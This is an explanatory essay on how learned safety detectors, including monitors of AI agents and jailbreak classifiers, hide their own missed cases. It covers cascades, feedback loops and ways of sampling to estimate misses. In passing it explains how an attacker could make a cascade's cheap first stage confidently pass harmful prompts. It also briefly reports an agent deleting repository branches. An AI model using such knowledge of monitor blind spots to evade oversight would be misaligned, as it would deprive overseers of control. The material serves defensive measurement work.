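# Learned safety detectors that cannot discover their own false negatives

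## What a detector's misses are and why they can stay hidden

A safety detector is a learned component that judges whether an item is harmful. The item may be a message, a whole conversation, a command that a software agent is about to run, or an answer that a model gives during its own training. Developers train the detector on examples labelled by people, run it on unlabelled traffic, and later retrain it on any new labels. The mistakes that matter most for safety are the harmful items it misses. Some ways of collecting labels reveal these misses, but others never do, so a team can retrain its detector repeatedly without learning that they exist.

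One of the three jobs these detectors do is monitoring what an AI system does. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, has a mode in which a classifier checks each action before it runs for destructive ones such as mass deletion of files, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The harm can be mundane. In one entry in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, a model misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository.

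A content classifier sorts text or images. A forum operator might send every comment to a commercial service that recommends blocking it, passing it to a moderator or doing nothing. *SITO* (2026) tests one such service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. People compare pairs of chatbot replies, the reward model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. If the reward model gives a high score to a confident but dangerous answer about a medicine dose, it has failed in the same way as a monitor that lets a destructive command run.

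### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most detectors produce a score and turn it into a decision using a fixed cut-off, called the threshold. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), monitors of AI agents produce a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and any score that reaches the threshold triggers an audit. The operator can adjust the threshold to the reviewers' capacity for false alarms. Items that reach the threshold are flagged, and all others are passed. A reward model often has no threshold, since training can use the score directly, and a low score then serves as a flag.

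A miss, or false negative, is a harmful item that the detector passes, and a false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless item that it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging generally reduces false alarms but adds misses. The two errors rarely do equal harm. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that carry out security testing, a miss is a forbidden action that the agent has executed, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human for approval. Approving one such action takes little effort, but people who approve harmless requests all day may stop reading them carefully.

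In a hypothetical deployment, a company's chat assistant handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The company's detector flags 2,000 exchanges, and 600 of those are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Passed | 400 | 997,600 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 600 of 2,000, or 30%. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the detector flags, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the detector flags, here 1,400 of 999,000, or about 0.14%. The 400 misses are among the 998,000 exchanges that the detector passed, roughly one in 2,500.

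Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless for traffic like this. The company's detector is right about 998,200 exchanges, or 99.82%, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.90%. Google gives a similar example in which a class makes up 1% of the data, so a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate.

Precision has a subtler weakness, which is that it depends on the traffic as much as on the detector. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

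precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

At the company's recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 98% if 10% of the traffic were harmful, 81% if 1% were, 30% at the actual rate of 0.1%, and 4% at 0.01%. Because precision varies this much with the base rate, *SITO* reports it separately for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the pessimistic end of the measured range for both recall and false alarms. Real base rates can be much lower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking, and cautions that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

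Benchmarks tend to hide this because their designers include many harmful cases to have something to measure. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid a common summary score that shifts with the base rate, and report recall at a false-alarm rate below 10%. That limit makes sense for comparing monitors, but a 10% rate would mean 99,900 false alarms a day on the company's traffic.

### What reviewers of flagged items can and cannot learn

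Suppose the company's reviewers read every flagged exchange, judge each one correctly, and read nothing else. By evening they have 2,000 labels, 600 "harmful" and 1,400 "harmless". They could get these same results whether the detector missed few harmful exchanges that day or many.

| Misses among passed items | Harmful items in all | Base rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.06% | 30% | 100% |
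| 400 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 30% | 60% |
| 9,000 | 9,600 | 0.96% | 30% | 6% |

The reviewers see the same 600 harmful exchanges in every row. They can calculate precision from the queue alone, since both numbers in the fraction come from flagged exchanges. They can also estimate the false-alarm rate fairly well, since it is 0.14% in all three rows. It barely varies because harmless exchanges make up nearly all the traffic whichever row is true. But they can't calculate recall from the queue, because recall's denominator includes the misses. Estimating the number of misses requires labels on exchanges the detector passed, so estimates of recall rely on sampling those exchanges.

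Watching the queue over time does not show reviewers whether misses have risen. Suppose the company raises its threshold, and the detector now flags 1,000 exchanges a day, 500 of them harmful. Precision has risen from 30% to 50%, and the reviewers have half as much to read. If the traffic has not changed, misses have risen from 400 to 500 a day. The reviewers see 100 fewer harmful exchanges a day, but a real fall in harmful use would produce the same drop, and they cannot tell from the queue which has happened.

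People discover some misses in other ways, such as when an engineer notices that a branch is missing or a user complains. These reports are useful, but they over-represent harms that leave a visible trace and have a victim inclined to report them. A user who wanted a harmful answer and received one has little reason to report it.

### How labels change a detector

The company may also have only these 2,000 labels for retraining, in which case the detector cannot learn from the misses the company doesn't know about.

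Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the correct ones. Google's *Linear regression* gives an example in which a model with two adjustable numbers predicts a car's miles per gallon from its weight, using data from seven cars. With both numbers at zero, the loss (the average squared error) is 303.71. The gradient is the set of slopes of the loss, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that number rises a little. Here the slopes are −119.7 and −34.3. Both are negative, so raising both numbers a little lowers the loss. The training procedure multiplies the size of each slope by 0.01 and raises the numbers by the results, to about 1.2 and 0.34. The loss drops to 170.84. The procedure then repeats with new slopes, and by the sixth iteration the loss is 42.17.

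The same principle applies to modern detectors, which may have billions of adjustable numbers. If the detector gives an exchange a score of 0.2 and a reviewer labels that exchange harmful, the loss on it is large, and the gradient indicates which changes would raise the score. Those changes usually raise the scores of similar exchanges too. An exchange without a label adds nothing to the loss and so nothing to the gradient. On the company's traffic, 998,000 exchanges a day go unlabeled, including the 400 misses. Retraining on the queue can correct a miss only if the miss resembles an exchange that the detector did flag.

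This condition is called one-sided feedback because the true label arrives after only one of the two possible decisions. It differs from a shortage of labels, since a team with a few labels from flagged and unflagged cases alike can still roughly estimate both kinds of error, while a team with one-sided feedback may measure its detector's false alarms very precisely and learn nothing about its misses.

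### Apple tasting, and a clash of words

The formal study of the problem goes back to *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). In the standard model of online learning, a program judges items one at a time and receives the right answer after each. In the paper's version, the program receives the right answer only when it accepts the item. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem about spotting bad apples in a packaging plant. The program looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it. It can make a mistake by tasting a rotten apple or by throwing away a good one, but it only finds out about the first kind.

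The pattern turned out to be common. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) found it in document search, where users cannot rate a document the search engine never showed them, and in advertising, where nobody can observe the response to an advertisement that did not run. It also warned that one-sided feedback can badly impair the perceptron, a classic learning algorithm that adjusts itself only after a known mistake. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, add an example from the courts. If a judge keeps a person in prison because a model predicts another crime, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Theorists are still working on how few mistakes a learner can make with this kind of feedback. Most recently, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order of the items, as a company does when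 it picks which applicants to interview.

In apple tasting, the learner sees an item's label only after accepting it, whereas a safety monitor gets labels only for items it flags, because those go to reviewers. The mathematics is the same if "taste" is read as "send to a reviewer", and the hidden errors are then the harmful items that were never sent. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies apple tasting in this way. Its classifier predicts whether a heuristic would disagree with an expert, and it learns the correct answer only when it predicts disagreement, so its unseen errors are the disagreements it failed to predict.

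In spam filtering, the field's favourite example, misses come to light and false alarms usually stay hidden, the reverse of the company's situation. Chase and Mehalel (2024) point out in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that users see what reaches the inbox and can report spam there, but usually do not see what went to the spam folder. The term "positive" can also confuse readers, because Google's teaching pages use it for spam and *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* uses it for legitimate mail.

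Hidden false alarms can mislead people as easily as hidden misses. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor and Fingal, 2007), an account of Google's own filter, treats the fact that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders as a demonstration of high precision. This is some evidence of precision, since a user who expects a message that doesn't arrive will probably look for it. But a user who rarely opens the folder will also rarely find unexpected messages that the filter put there by mistake.

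The other clash is over the term "false positive". Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with automatic answer checkers, which reward a response if it passes, so "positive" means "accepted as correct". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one. The labels swap for a detector meant to catch bad responses: the survey's false positive is a miss, and its false negative is a false alarm. The survey reports that, on one set of mathematics problems, a checker built on fixed rules had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model in the same role had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. A reader who applied the detector's definitions to these figures would wrongly conclude that the rule-based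 checker let bad answers through and never raised a false alarm. It actually accepted no incorrect answers and rejected about a tenth of the correct ones, while the language model accepted about a third of the incorrect ones.

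## Tracing what happens to a missed case

A team can find out whether misses go undiscovered in its setup by tracing a hypothetical case, which requires no new data. The team imagines a harmful item that the detector passes, then follows it through the system until some event gives it a correct label or nobody will look at it again.

Suppose a user asks the company's assistant for a phone script that will convince an elderly man his grandson needs bail money, and the assistant writes it. The detector gives the exchange a score of 0.31. The threshold is 0.5, so the exchange passes. The team then asks four questions:

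1. What event would show that this exchange was harmful?
2. Who would see that event?
3. How long would it take?
4. Would the label enter the training data?

The reviewers won't see this exchange, and the user has no reason to complain. The man may lose his savings and go to his bank or the police, but neither would know that an assistant wrote the script. If detectives found the script on the user's laptop and wrote to the company, their letter would reach the legal department months after the exchange, and the engineers who retrain the detector might never hear of it. The fourth question is easy to forget, because a company can know about a miss and still retrain the detector without including it.

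The team should also trace a false alarm, because comparing the two traces shows which kind of error goes undetected in this setup. If the detector flags a novelist's request for a similar phone call in a crime story, a reviewer reads the exchange that afternoon and labels it harmless, and the next retraining includes that label.

The trace has to start before the detector, because some items never reach it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models and reports that infrastructure bugs can compromise them as effectively as a deliberate attack. An exchange that skips the detector because of a bug has no score, so lowering the threshold would not catch it.

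### The action that reveals the label

In every setup, some action reveals an item's true label, so errors come to light only among the items that receive that action. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans as an example. A lender scores each applicant, accepts those at or above a threshold, and learns who repays only among the people it accepted. It discovers its bad loans but never the good customers it turned away. The company has the reverse problem because flagging reveals its labels, so it discovers its false alarms but never the cases it missed.

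*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) puts this as a formula, for a design in which a quick predictor decides which candidate actions a system carries out. If *p*(*i*) is how common items of kind *i* are, and *e*(*i*) is the chance that the system takes the revealing action on them, then

share of kind *i* in the training data ∝ *p*(*i*) × *e*(*i*).

For the company, *e* is 1 for flagged exchanges and 0 for passed ones. As a result, 30% of its labelled exchanges are harmful, compared with 0.1% of its traffic. The zero is a bigger problem than this distortion, because collecting labels for a year instead of a day multiplies the number of labelled exchanges by 365 but still adds none like the bail script.

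The table applies the four questions to seven common setups.

| Setup | What would label a miss | Who sees it, and when | Does the label enter training? | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People label a random sample of all traffic | A reviewer reads it, if chance selects it | Reviewer, within days | Yes | Neither kind, apart from sampling error |
| People review flagged items only | Nothing | Nobody | No | Misses |
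| The system blocks requests before a response exists | A report of harm after a request passed | Victim or user, after weeks or never | Only if someone passes it on | False alarms, and any misses that nobody reports |
| A cascade | Nothing, if the cheap stage passed it | Nobody | No | Misses by the cheap stage |
| The detector learns "normal" from live traffic | Nothing | Nobody | Yes, as normal | Misses |
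| The same model supplies the labels | Nothing outside the model | Nobody | Yes, with the model's own mistake | Both |
| Card payments | The cardholder disputes the charge | Bank, after days or months | Yes | False alarms among blocked payments, and frauds that nobody disputes |

Random sampling can reveal both errors because it selects items by chance, regardless of the detector's score. But it can be slow, since a random sample of 1,000 of the company's exchanges would contain, on average, one harmful exchange.

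A blocked case may have no label. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates cases where everyone has a label but the decision-maker can't see it from cases where a label exists only after acceptance. A forum comment that a classifier removes still exists, and a moderator can read it the next day. If a classifier blocks a prompt before the assistant answers, a reviewer can judge the prompt but not the exchange, since the assistant might have refused or replied harmlessly. Unlike a lender, the company can run the blocked case through afterward, by giving the prompt to the assistant in a closed test environment and reading the output.

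When one model labels another's training data, the second can learn the first's mistakes, so comparing their outputs shows agreement instead of revealing the error. Cunningham and colleagues trained a small detector on scores from a larger classifier. They had built that classifier from the same Claude model whose internal signals the small detector uses. If the larger classifier wrongly gives a harmful exchange a score of 0.02, training pushes the small detector towards 0.02 as well. This seems to have done little damage here, since training on labels taken directly from their synthetic data gave similar performance. They could check the detector against about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the safeguards, with the harm in each response graded by a separate procedure.

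### Misses that come back by themselves

Card fraud is one of the better cases because the victim of a missed fraud receives a bill. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how a working system handles a payment. Fixed rules block the most obvious frauds before authorisation. A classifier and more rules then score the authorised payments and raise alerts on the riskiest. Investigators phone the cardholders to ask whether those payments were genuine. A fraud that raises no alert can still be discovered if the cardholder notices and disputes it.

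Cardholders typically have 120 days to dispute a payment, according to *How disputes work*, a guide for merchants from the payments company Stripe. Some evidence arrives sooner, because card issuers must report payments they suspect are fraudulent. These reports are less certain than disputes. About 40% of those on Visa and Mastercard payments turn into fraud disputes if the merchant does not refund the payment. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delays in one real system. Its operators blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most of the rest within a week to ten days.

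These delays matter because, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain, the system counts a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set number of days, then adds it to the classifier's training data. If the bank waited only one day, it would train the classifier on the frauds from most compromised cards as examples of genuine payments. Even if it waited months, a fraud that the cardholder overlooked would still be labeled genuine. This is worse than having no label, because the classifier learns to pass similar payments.

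When a bank blocks a payment, however, it does not learn whether the block was wrong, because no cardholder can dispute a payment that never happened. Stripe has addressed this gap by reversing some of its blocks at random.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that when investigators confirm a fraud, they also check all the recent payments on that card, and so label some payments that raised no alert. The chat company's reviewers could likewise read a user's other exchanges after confirming a harmful one. They would find the bail script this way only if the same user had set off the detector with something else.

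A bad outcome after a detector clears a case does not always mean the detector missed something. In breast screening, doctors call a tumour that appears between a clear mammogram and the next appointment an interval cancer. *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* followed 645,764 women. Screening found 5,307 cancers, and another 1,653 were interval cancers. Teams of radiologists reviewed 1,012 of the interval cancers and judged 235 to be false negatives, meaning the earlier reader should have seen the tumour. In 489 cases the earlier mammogram showed nothing, and the rest had only minimal signs or were tumours that mammograms don't show. Counting all 1,012 as reading errors would have overstated the errors about fourfold. When a victim or the police report harm, the company would need a similar second reading to decide whether the exchange contained enough evidence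 for any detector to flag it.

Employee reports serve the same purpose when companies monitor their own AI agents. OpenAI ran a monitor on tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, according to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. These reports are a check on misses because employees noticed the cases without the monitor's help. But they cover only misbehaviour that an employee can notice. If the monitor missed an agent's mistake in a file that nobody opens, no employee would report it either.

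### Cascades and the items that get no second opinion

A cascade is a chain of detectors in which one that uses little compute selects what a more compute-intensive one examines. Anthropic built one to catch jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Cunningham and colleagues' first version, a small classifier checks every exchange, and a classifier that uses about three times as much compute checks the roughly 10% that the small one flags. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the small one uses about 0.33 and the large one adds an average of 0.1 across all exchanges, so the small classifier accounts for about 77% of the total. Together with other engineering changes, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with running one large classifier on every exchange.

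In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an exchange that the small classifier flags goes to the large classifier instead of being refused, so the small classifier can flag generously. The developers set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data, which come from people deliberately attacking the system. This directly tests for misses at the first stage, but only for attacks like those in the data.

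In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads activations the guarded model already computes as it writes. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the developers ran this version in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic alongside the live system. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the larger classifier 45%, and flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Out of a million exchanges, it would flag about 500, pass about 54,500 after both detectors had scored them, and pass about 945,000 on the probe's score alone.

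The probe flagged each of the 54,500 exchanges but the combined score did not, so engineers could look for harmful ones by reviewing these disagreements. A harmful exchange among the 945,000 has only one low score, like hundreds of thousands of harmless exchanges.

No improvement to the larger classifier can recover these misses. If *r*₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates, and *r*₂ is the share of those that the system then flags, then

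recall of the whole cascade = *r*₁ × *r*₂.

Suppose *r*₁ is 80% and *r*₂ is 95%. The cascade catches 76% of harmful exchanges, and a perfect second stage would raise this only to 80%. A team that labelled only escalated exchanges would measure 95% and might well spend its effort on the second stage, even though the first stage causes most of the misses.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had described this weakness the year before in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They tested cascades that treated an input as harmless unless the first stage passed it on. Some of these slightly outperformed the strongest classifier alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the first removed many of the second's false alarms. They warned that this gain might disappear if an attacker can make the weaker first model certain that a prompt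 is safe, because the stronger model then never checks it. They suggested having the first stage sort inputs into definitely harmless, definitely harmful and unsure, and pass on only the unsure ones.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies this three-way split to detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe passes any prompt that scores at or below a lower threshold and flags any that scores at or above an upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower error on the test data than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

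| Out of a million items | Anthropic, first version | Anthropic, production version | Gemini probe with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage examines | 100,000 | 55,000 | 80,000 |
| First stage decides alone | 900,000, all passed | 945,000, all passed | 920,000, some passed and some flagged |

The Gemini column applies the 8% share from the test data to a million prompts, but the share in real traffic would be different. With two thresholds, confident errors of both kinds get no second check. A reviewer or a user complaint may still reveal that a prompt above the upper threshold was harmless, but neither will reveal that a prompt below the lower threshold was harmful.

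With a single threshold, the probe that the researchers selected missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories, while the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. For attacks that built up over several turns, the probe missed 26% and the language model missed 14%. The language model could correct some of the probe's misses, but only where the probe was unsure. The researchers chose thresholds using a measure that weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. This weighting is reasonable because real attacks are rare, but it favours passing doubtful prompts.

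Kramár and colleagues show that a cascade has the lowest error when it uses one fixed pair of thresholds, without any randomness. Their argument holds for a dataset in which every label is known, so checking a confident case again gains nothing. On live traffic the labels are unknown, and with fixed thresholds, prompts that score outside the middle band never get a second check. If attackers find a style of prompt that the probe scores very low, the cascade will not produce the labels that would reveal the probe's mistakes.

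### When a missed event becomes part of "normal"

Some detectors have no examples of harm to learn from, so they learn what ordinary activity looks like from live data and flag whatever departs from it. When such a detector misses a harmful case, it uses that case as evidence of what is ordinary.

Engineers met this problem early in video surveillance. A simple way to find moving objects is to average many frames into a background image and look for differences from it. *Image Segmentation in Video Sequences* (2013) explains that slow or stationary vehicles corrupt the average until detection fails completely. It describes a 1994 fix that updates the background only with pixels the system has not identified as moving objects. This keeps detected vehicles out of the background, but missed vehicles still enter it. *An Adaptive GMM Approach to Background Subtraction* (2013) describes a method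 in which an object that stays still for long enough also becomes background. It proposes making use of this by treating movement followed by a long stillness as a possible sign of abandoned luggage.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at*, followed misses of this sort through a whole system. Their aircraft-mounted camera has too weak a radio link to send video, so onboard software analyses it and sends only short reports. An object detector finds vehicles and people, and a tracker follows each one from frame to frame. The software then scores how unusual each object's location is. Objects in unusual places go to a model that compares their image with the operator's written description of what to look for. The comparison raises or lowers a running evidence score, and the software sends a report if the score reaches 3.807.

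The researchers staged four events in and around a car park and recorded a 211-second flight over them. The software reported one, a silver sedan that had stopped on the street, and raised no false alarms. The researchers then went through a 3,187-row log to find where in its processing the software had lost the other three events.

| Staged event | Furthest point it reached | Measurement there |
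|---|---|---|
| Two people making a handover | Detection and tracking | No track matched them |
| Black pickup | Location test | 0.129, with 0.55 needed |
| Dark car | Evidence score | 3.192, with 3.807 needed |

The handover never entered the later stages, so their settings could not affect it. The log covered only objects the tracker followed, so it could not show whether the detector had missed the pair or the tracker had failed to follow them. The dark car passed the location test 539 times, nearly as often as the sedan's 543, but then did not have enough evidence. The researchers could not separate the effect of the image comparison from those of the schedule and the weights.

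The pickup is the clearest case of absorption. The software divides the ground into cells, counts visits to each cell, and scores a location as

1 − (*v*/*v*_max)^0.35,

where *v* is the number of visits to the object's own cell and *v*_max is the number for the busiest cell. Each reading of an object's position can add to the count for the cell it is in. The pickup stayed in one place for the whole flight, and a score of 0.129 means that its cell had about two-thirds as many visits as the busiest one. To pass the test, the cell would have needed fewer than about a tenth as many. The pickup had made its own parking place look normal.

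The researchers recalculated the results with a looser test that also counted unusual speed and unusually long stops, but the pickup still never passed. Its speed was zero, and the software compared the length of its stop with an average that the pickup itself had raised.

The software was supposed to learn only from objects moving above a minimum speed, so that parked vehicles would not affect the counts. But small wobbles in the box drawn around a parked vehicle registered as movement, and one parked pickup measured 6.21 pixels a second. When the researchers corrected the measurement, the number of observations available for learning fell from 228 to 33. The software needs 120 before it will score locations, so without the error that hid the pickup, it could not have reported anything from this flight, including the sedan, which was the flight's only success.

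Another rule could make an early mistake permanent. Once the evidence for an object fell below −1.5, the software classed the object as hopeless and stopped sending it for image comparison. The evidence could still rise in principle, but the comparison that might have raised it no longer ran. On the flight with staged events, the software ran 12 comparisons and declined 1,431, 57 because the object was hopeless and the rest because the object had not changed. On a control flight with no staged events, it declined 2,003, including 1,272 because the object was hopeless. The researchers do not attribute any of the three misses to this rule. A chat company could easily create an equivalent rule by exempting users from checks after a few harmless exchanges.

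The study is too small to support a detection rate, and Venkat and Anjali do not quote one. With the corrected software, the system found one of seven staged events on four flights, and on two of the four it never gathered enough observations to score locations. It correctly reported nothing on the control flight. The people who built the system also staged the events and recorded when they happened. In a separate test on synthetic video, with a crude substitute for the image comparison, the software found none of six events and sent two false reports. The study is useful for showing how each miss happened.

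It also shows that a detector's efficiency can be misleading. The original software sent about one bit for every 42,000 bits of video on the flight with staged events. Its best ratio, one for every 156,000, came on the control flight, because there was nothing to report.

In the company's traffic, absorption would depend on how similar the missed exchanges were. Suppose the detector learned "normal" from the last 30 days of passed exchanges. At 400 misses a day, about 12,000 harmful exchanges would sit among nearly 30 million. If they covered hundreds of unrelated topics, they would barely change what the detector treated as normal. If most were versions of the bail script, requests of that kind would stop looking rare. Venkat and Anjali list several ways to break the loop, none of which they had built: learning only from material that people believe is clean, learning what is normal once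 and then freezing it, carrying it over from earlier flights, or marking places where an object's presence is never normal. The company could freeze a reviewed month of traffic as its reference, but would have to replace it as honest users' habits changed.

### What the log has to record

The gaps in the flight records suggest what the company should store for each exchange:

- **An entry for every exchange that arrives**, even if no detector scores it. The flight log began with tracked objects, so it had nothing on the handover.
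- **The last stage it reached, with the score and threshold there.** The pickup and the dark car both went unreported, but they need different repairs.
- **The reason for any check that did not run**, such as "unchanged" or "hopeless".
- **The age of the latest judgment.** On the flight with staged events, the software reused 12 image comparisons for 1,443 updates to the evidence, so a long run of updates could rest on one answer.
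- **The exact version and settings, and whether the detector was able to flag anything.** A laboratory ran the software on the same video with the same declared settings and got three reports instead of one, and the records did not show why. On the flights with too few observations, the aircraft kept sending its regular "still working" signal although it could not have reported an event.
- **Whether the exchange entered the training data or the picture of normal, and with what label.** An engineer who later confirms a miss can then remove or correct it.
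- **Where the label came from and when.** A reviewer's judgment and a default after 30 quiet days should not look the same in the training data.

The company would need to keep these records for all 1,000,000 exchanges a day, because it cannot know which of the 998,000 passed ones will turn out to matter. Venkat and Anjali could begin their trace because they had staged the events and recorded when each one happened. The company has no such list for its real traffic, so it would have to plant known harmful exchanges or find some real misses before it could use the log to see where they stop.

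## Estimating how many cases are missed

The company cannot read 998,000 passed exchanges a day, but it can read some of them and estimate how many misses the rest contain. The simplest method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample from the day's passed exchanges, giving each the same chance of selection.
2. Have reviewers label the sample without seeing the detector's scores.
3. Divide the number of harmful exchanges they find by the sample size, and multiply by 998,000. The result estimates the day's misses.
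4. Divide the detector's 600 catches by the sum of the catches and the estimated misses. The result estimates recall.

Suppose the reviewers have time for 3,000 exchanges. Each one represents about 333 passed exchanges, so finding one harmful exchange in the sample gives an estimate of 333 misses and a recall of 600/933, or 64%. The true number of misses is 400, so a sample of this size contains 1.2 of them on average, and the company's estimate depends heavily on luck.

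| Harmful exchanges in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 333 | 64% |
| 2 | 22% | 665 | 47% |
| 3 | 9% | 998 | 38% |
| 4 or more | 3% | 1,331 or more | 31% or less |

The estimated number of misses would average 400 over many days, but the company sees only one row of the table each day, and it sees the first row on about 30% of days.

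### What a clean sample can prove

"Reviewers checked 3,000 passed exchanges and found no harm" sounds reassuring, but it rules out less than it seems to. If a share π of the passed exchanges is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − π)^*n*. The usual upper limit is the value of π at which this chance falls to 5%:

π_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

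For a clean sample of 3,000, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.1%. At that rate, there would be 998 misses a day among the passed exchanges, and recall would be only 38%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the company would have to rule out more than 67 misses a day, a rate of 0.0067%. This takes a clean sample of about 45,000.

Even a good detector would usually fail that test. If its recall were exactly 90%, a sample of 45,000 would contain no misses only 5% of the time, by the definition of the limit. To have an even chance of passing, the detector would need a recall of about 97.5%, which allows only about 15 missed exchanges a day. A sample of the same size would contain about 18 exchanges missed by the company's actual detector.

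Measuring a miss rate takes more labels than putting a limit on it. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules, and says that an error of no more than 20% requires roughly 100 violating videos in the sample. For the rarer kinds of violation, uniform samples usually contained none. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, give the number of labels needed for a 95% margin of 20% either way, which for a rate *p* is

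*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (0.2² × *p*).

At a rate of 0.1%, this comes to 95,941 labels. At the company's rate of 0.04%, it comes to about 240,000, which would include about 96 misses. The company could then estimate that it misses between 320 and 480 exchanges a day, which puts its recall between 56% and 65%. The person who labelled Reddit comments for Wei and colleagues did about 600 an hour. At that pace, 240,000 labels would take 400 hours, and chat exchanges are usually longer than Reddit comments. The company could label 3,000 exchanges a day for 80 days, but it would learn only the average for that period, during which both the detector and its users may have changed.

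### Reading more where misses are likely

The detector's scores can reduce this work, because many misses score only a little below the threshold. Suppose 300 of the 400 misses are among the 20,000 passed exchanges with the highest scores, and the other 100 are scattered through the remaining 978,000. The company labels a random sample from each group, estimates the misses in each, and adds the two estimates. Statisticians call the groups strata and the method stratified sampling. With 1,500 labels in each group, the results would look like this:

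| | 20,000 highest-scored | Other 978,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True misses | 300 | 100 |
| Average number in the sample | 22.5 | 0.15 |
| Passed exchanges that each label stands for | 13.3 | 652 |
| Standard error of the estimated misses | 63 | 255 |

The company can estimate the 300 misses in the high-scored group to within about 120. In the confidently passed remainder, its reviewers will find nothing on 86% of days and one miss on most other days, and each miss they find adds 652 to the estimate. The overall standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is 263, compared with 365 for a simple random sample of 3,000. Variance, the square of the standard error, adds up across the two groups, and the remainder contributes 94% of it.

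On a typical day the reviewers would find about 22 misses in the first group and none in the second, so the company would estimate recall at about 67%. But by the rule of three, 1,500 clean labels from the second group are consistent with up to 1,956 misses there. With the 300 in the first group, recall could be as low as 21%. This is a weaker guarantee than the 38% from a clean random sample of 3,000, because the company has moved half its labels away from the bulk of its traffic.

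Giving the remainder more labels makes the estimate more precise. For a fixed total, the standard error is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the group's size and *p* its miss rate. Here that means about 590 labels for the high-scored group and 2,410 for the remainder, which lowers the standard error to 225. With this split, the company could estimate its misses to within 20% using about 91,000 labels instead of 240,000.

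Under the better split, each high-scored exchange is still about 12 times as likely to be chosen as one of the others. Liu derives a general rule for this, that when harm is rare, an item's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of the rate of harm among items with the same score. A team doesn't know that rate in advance, so it has to estimate it from old samples.

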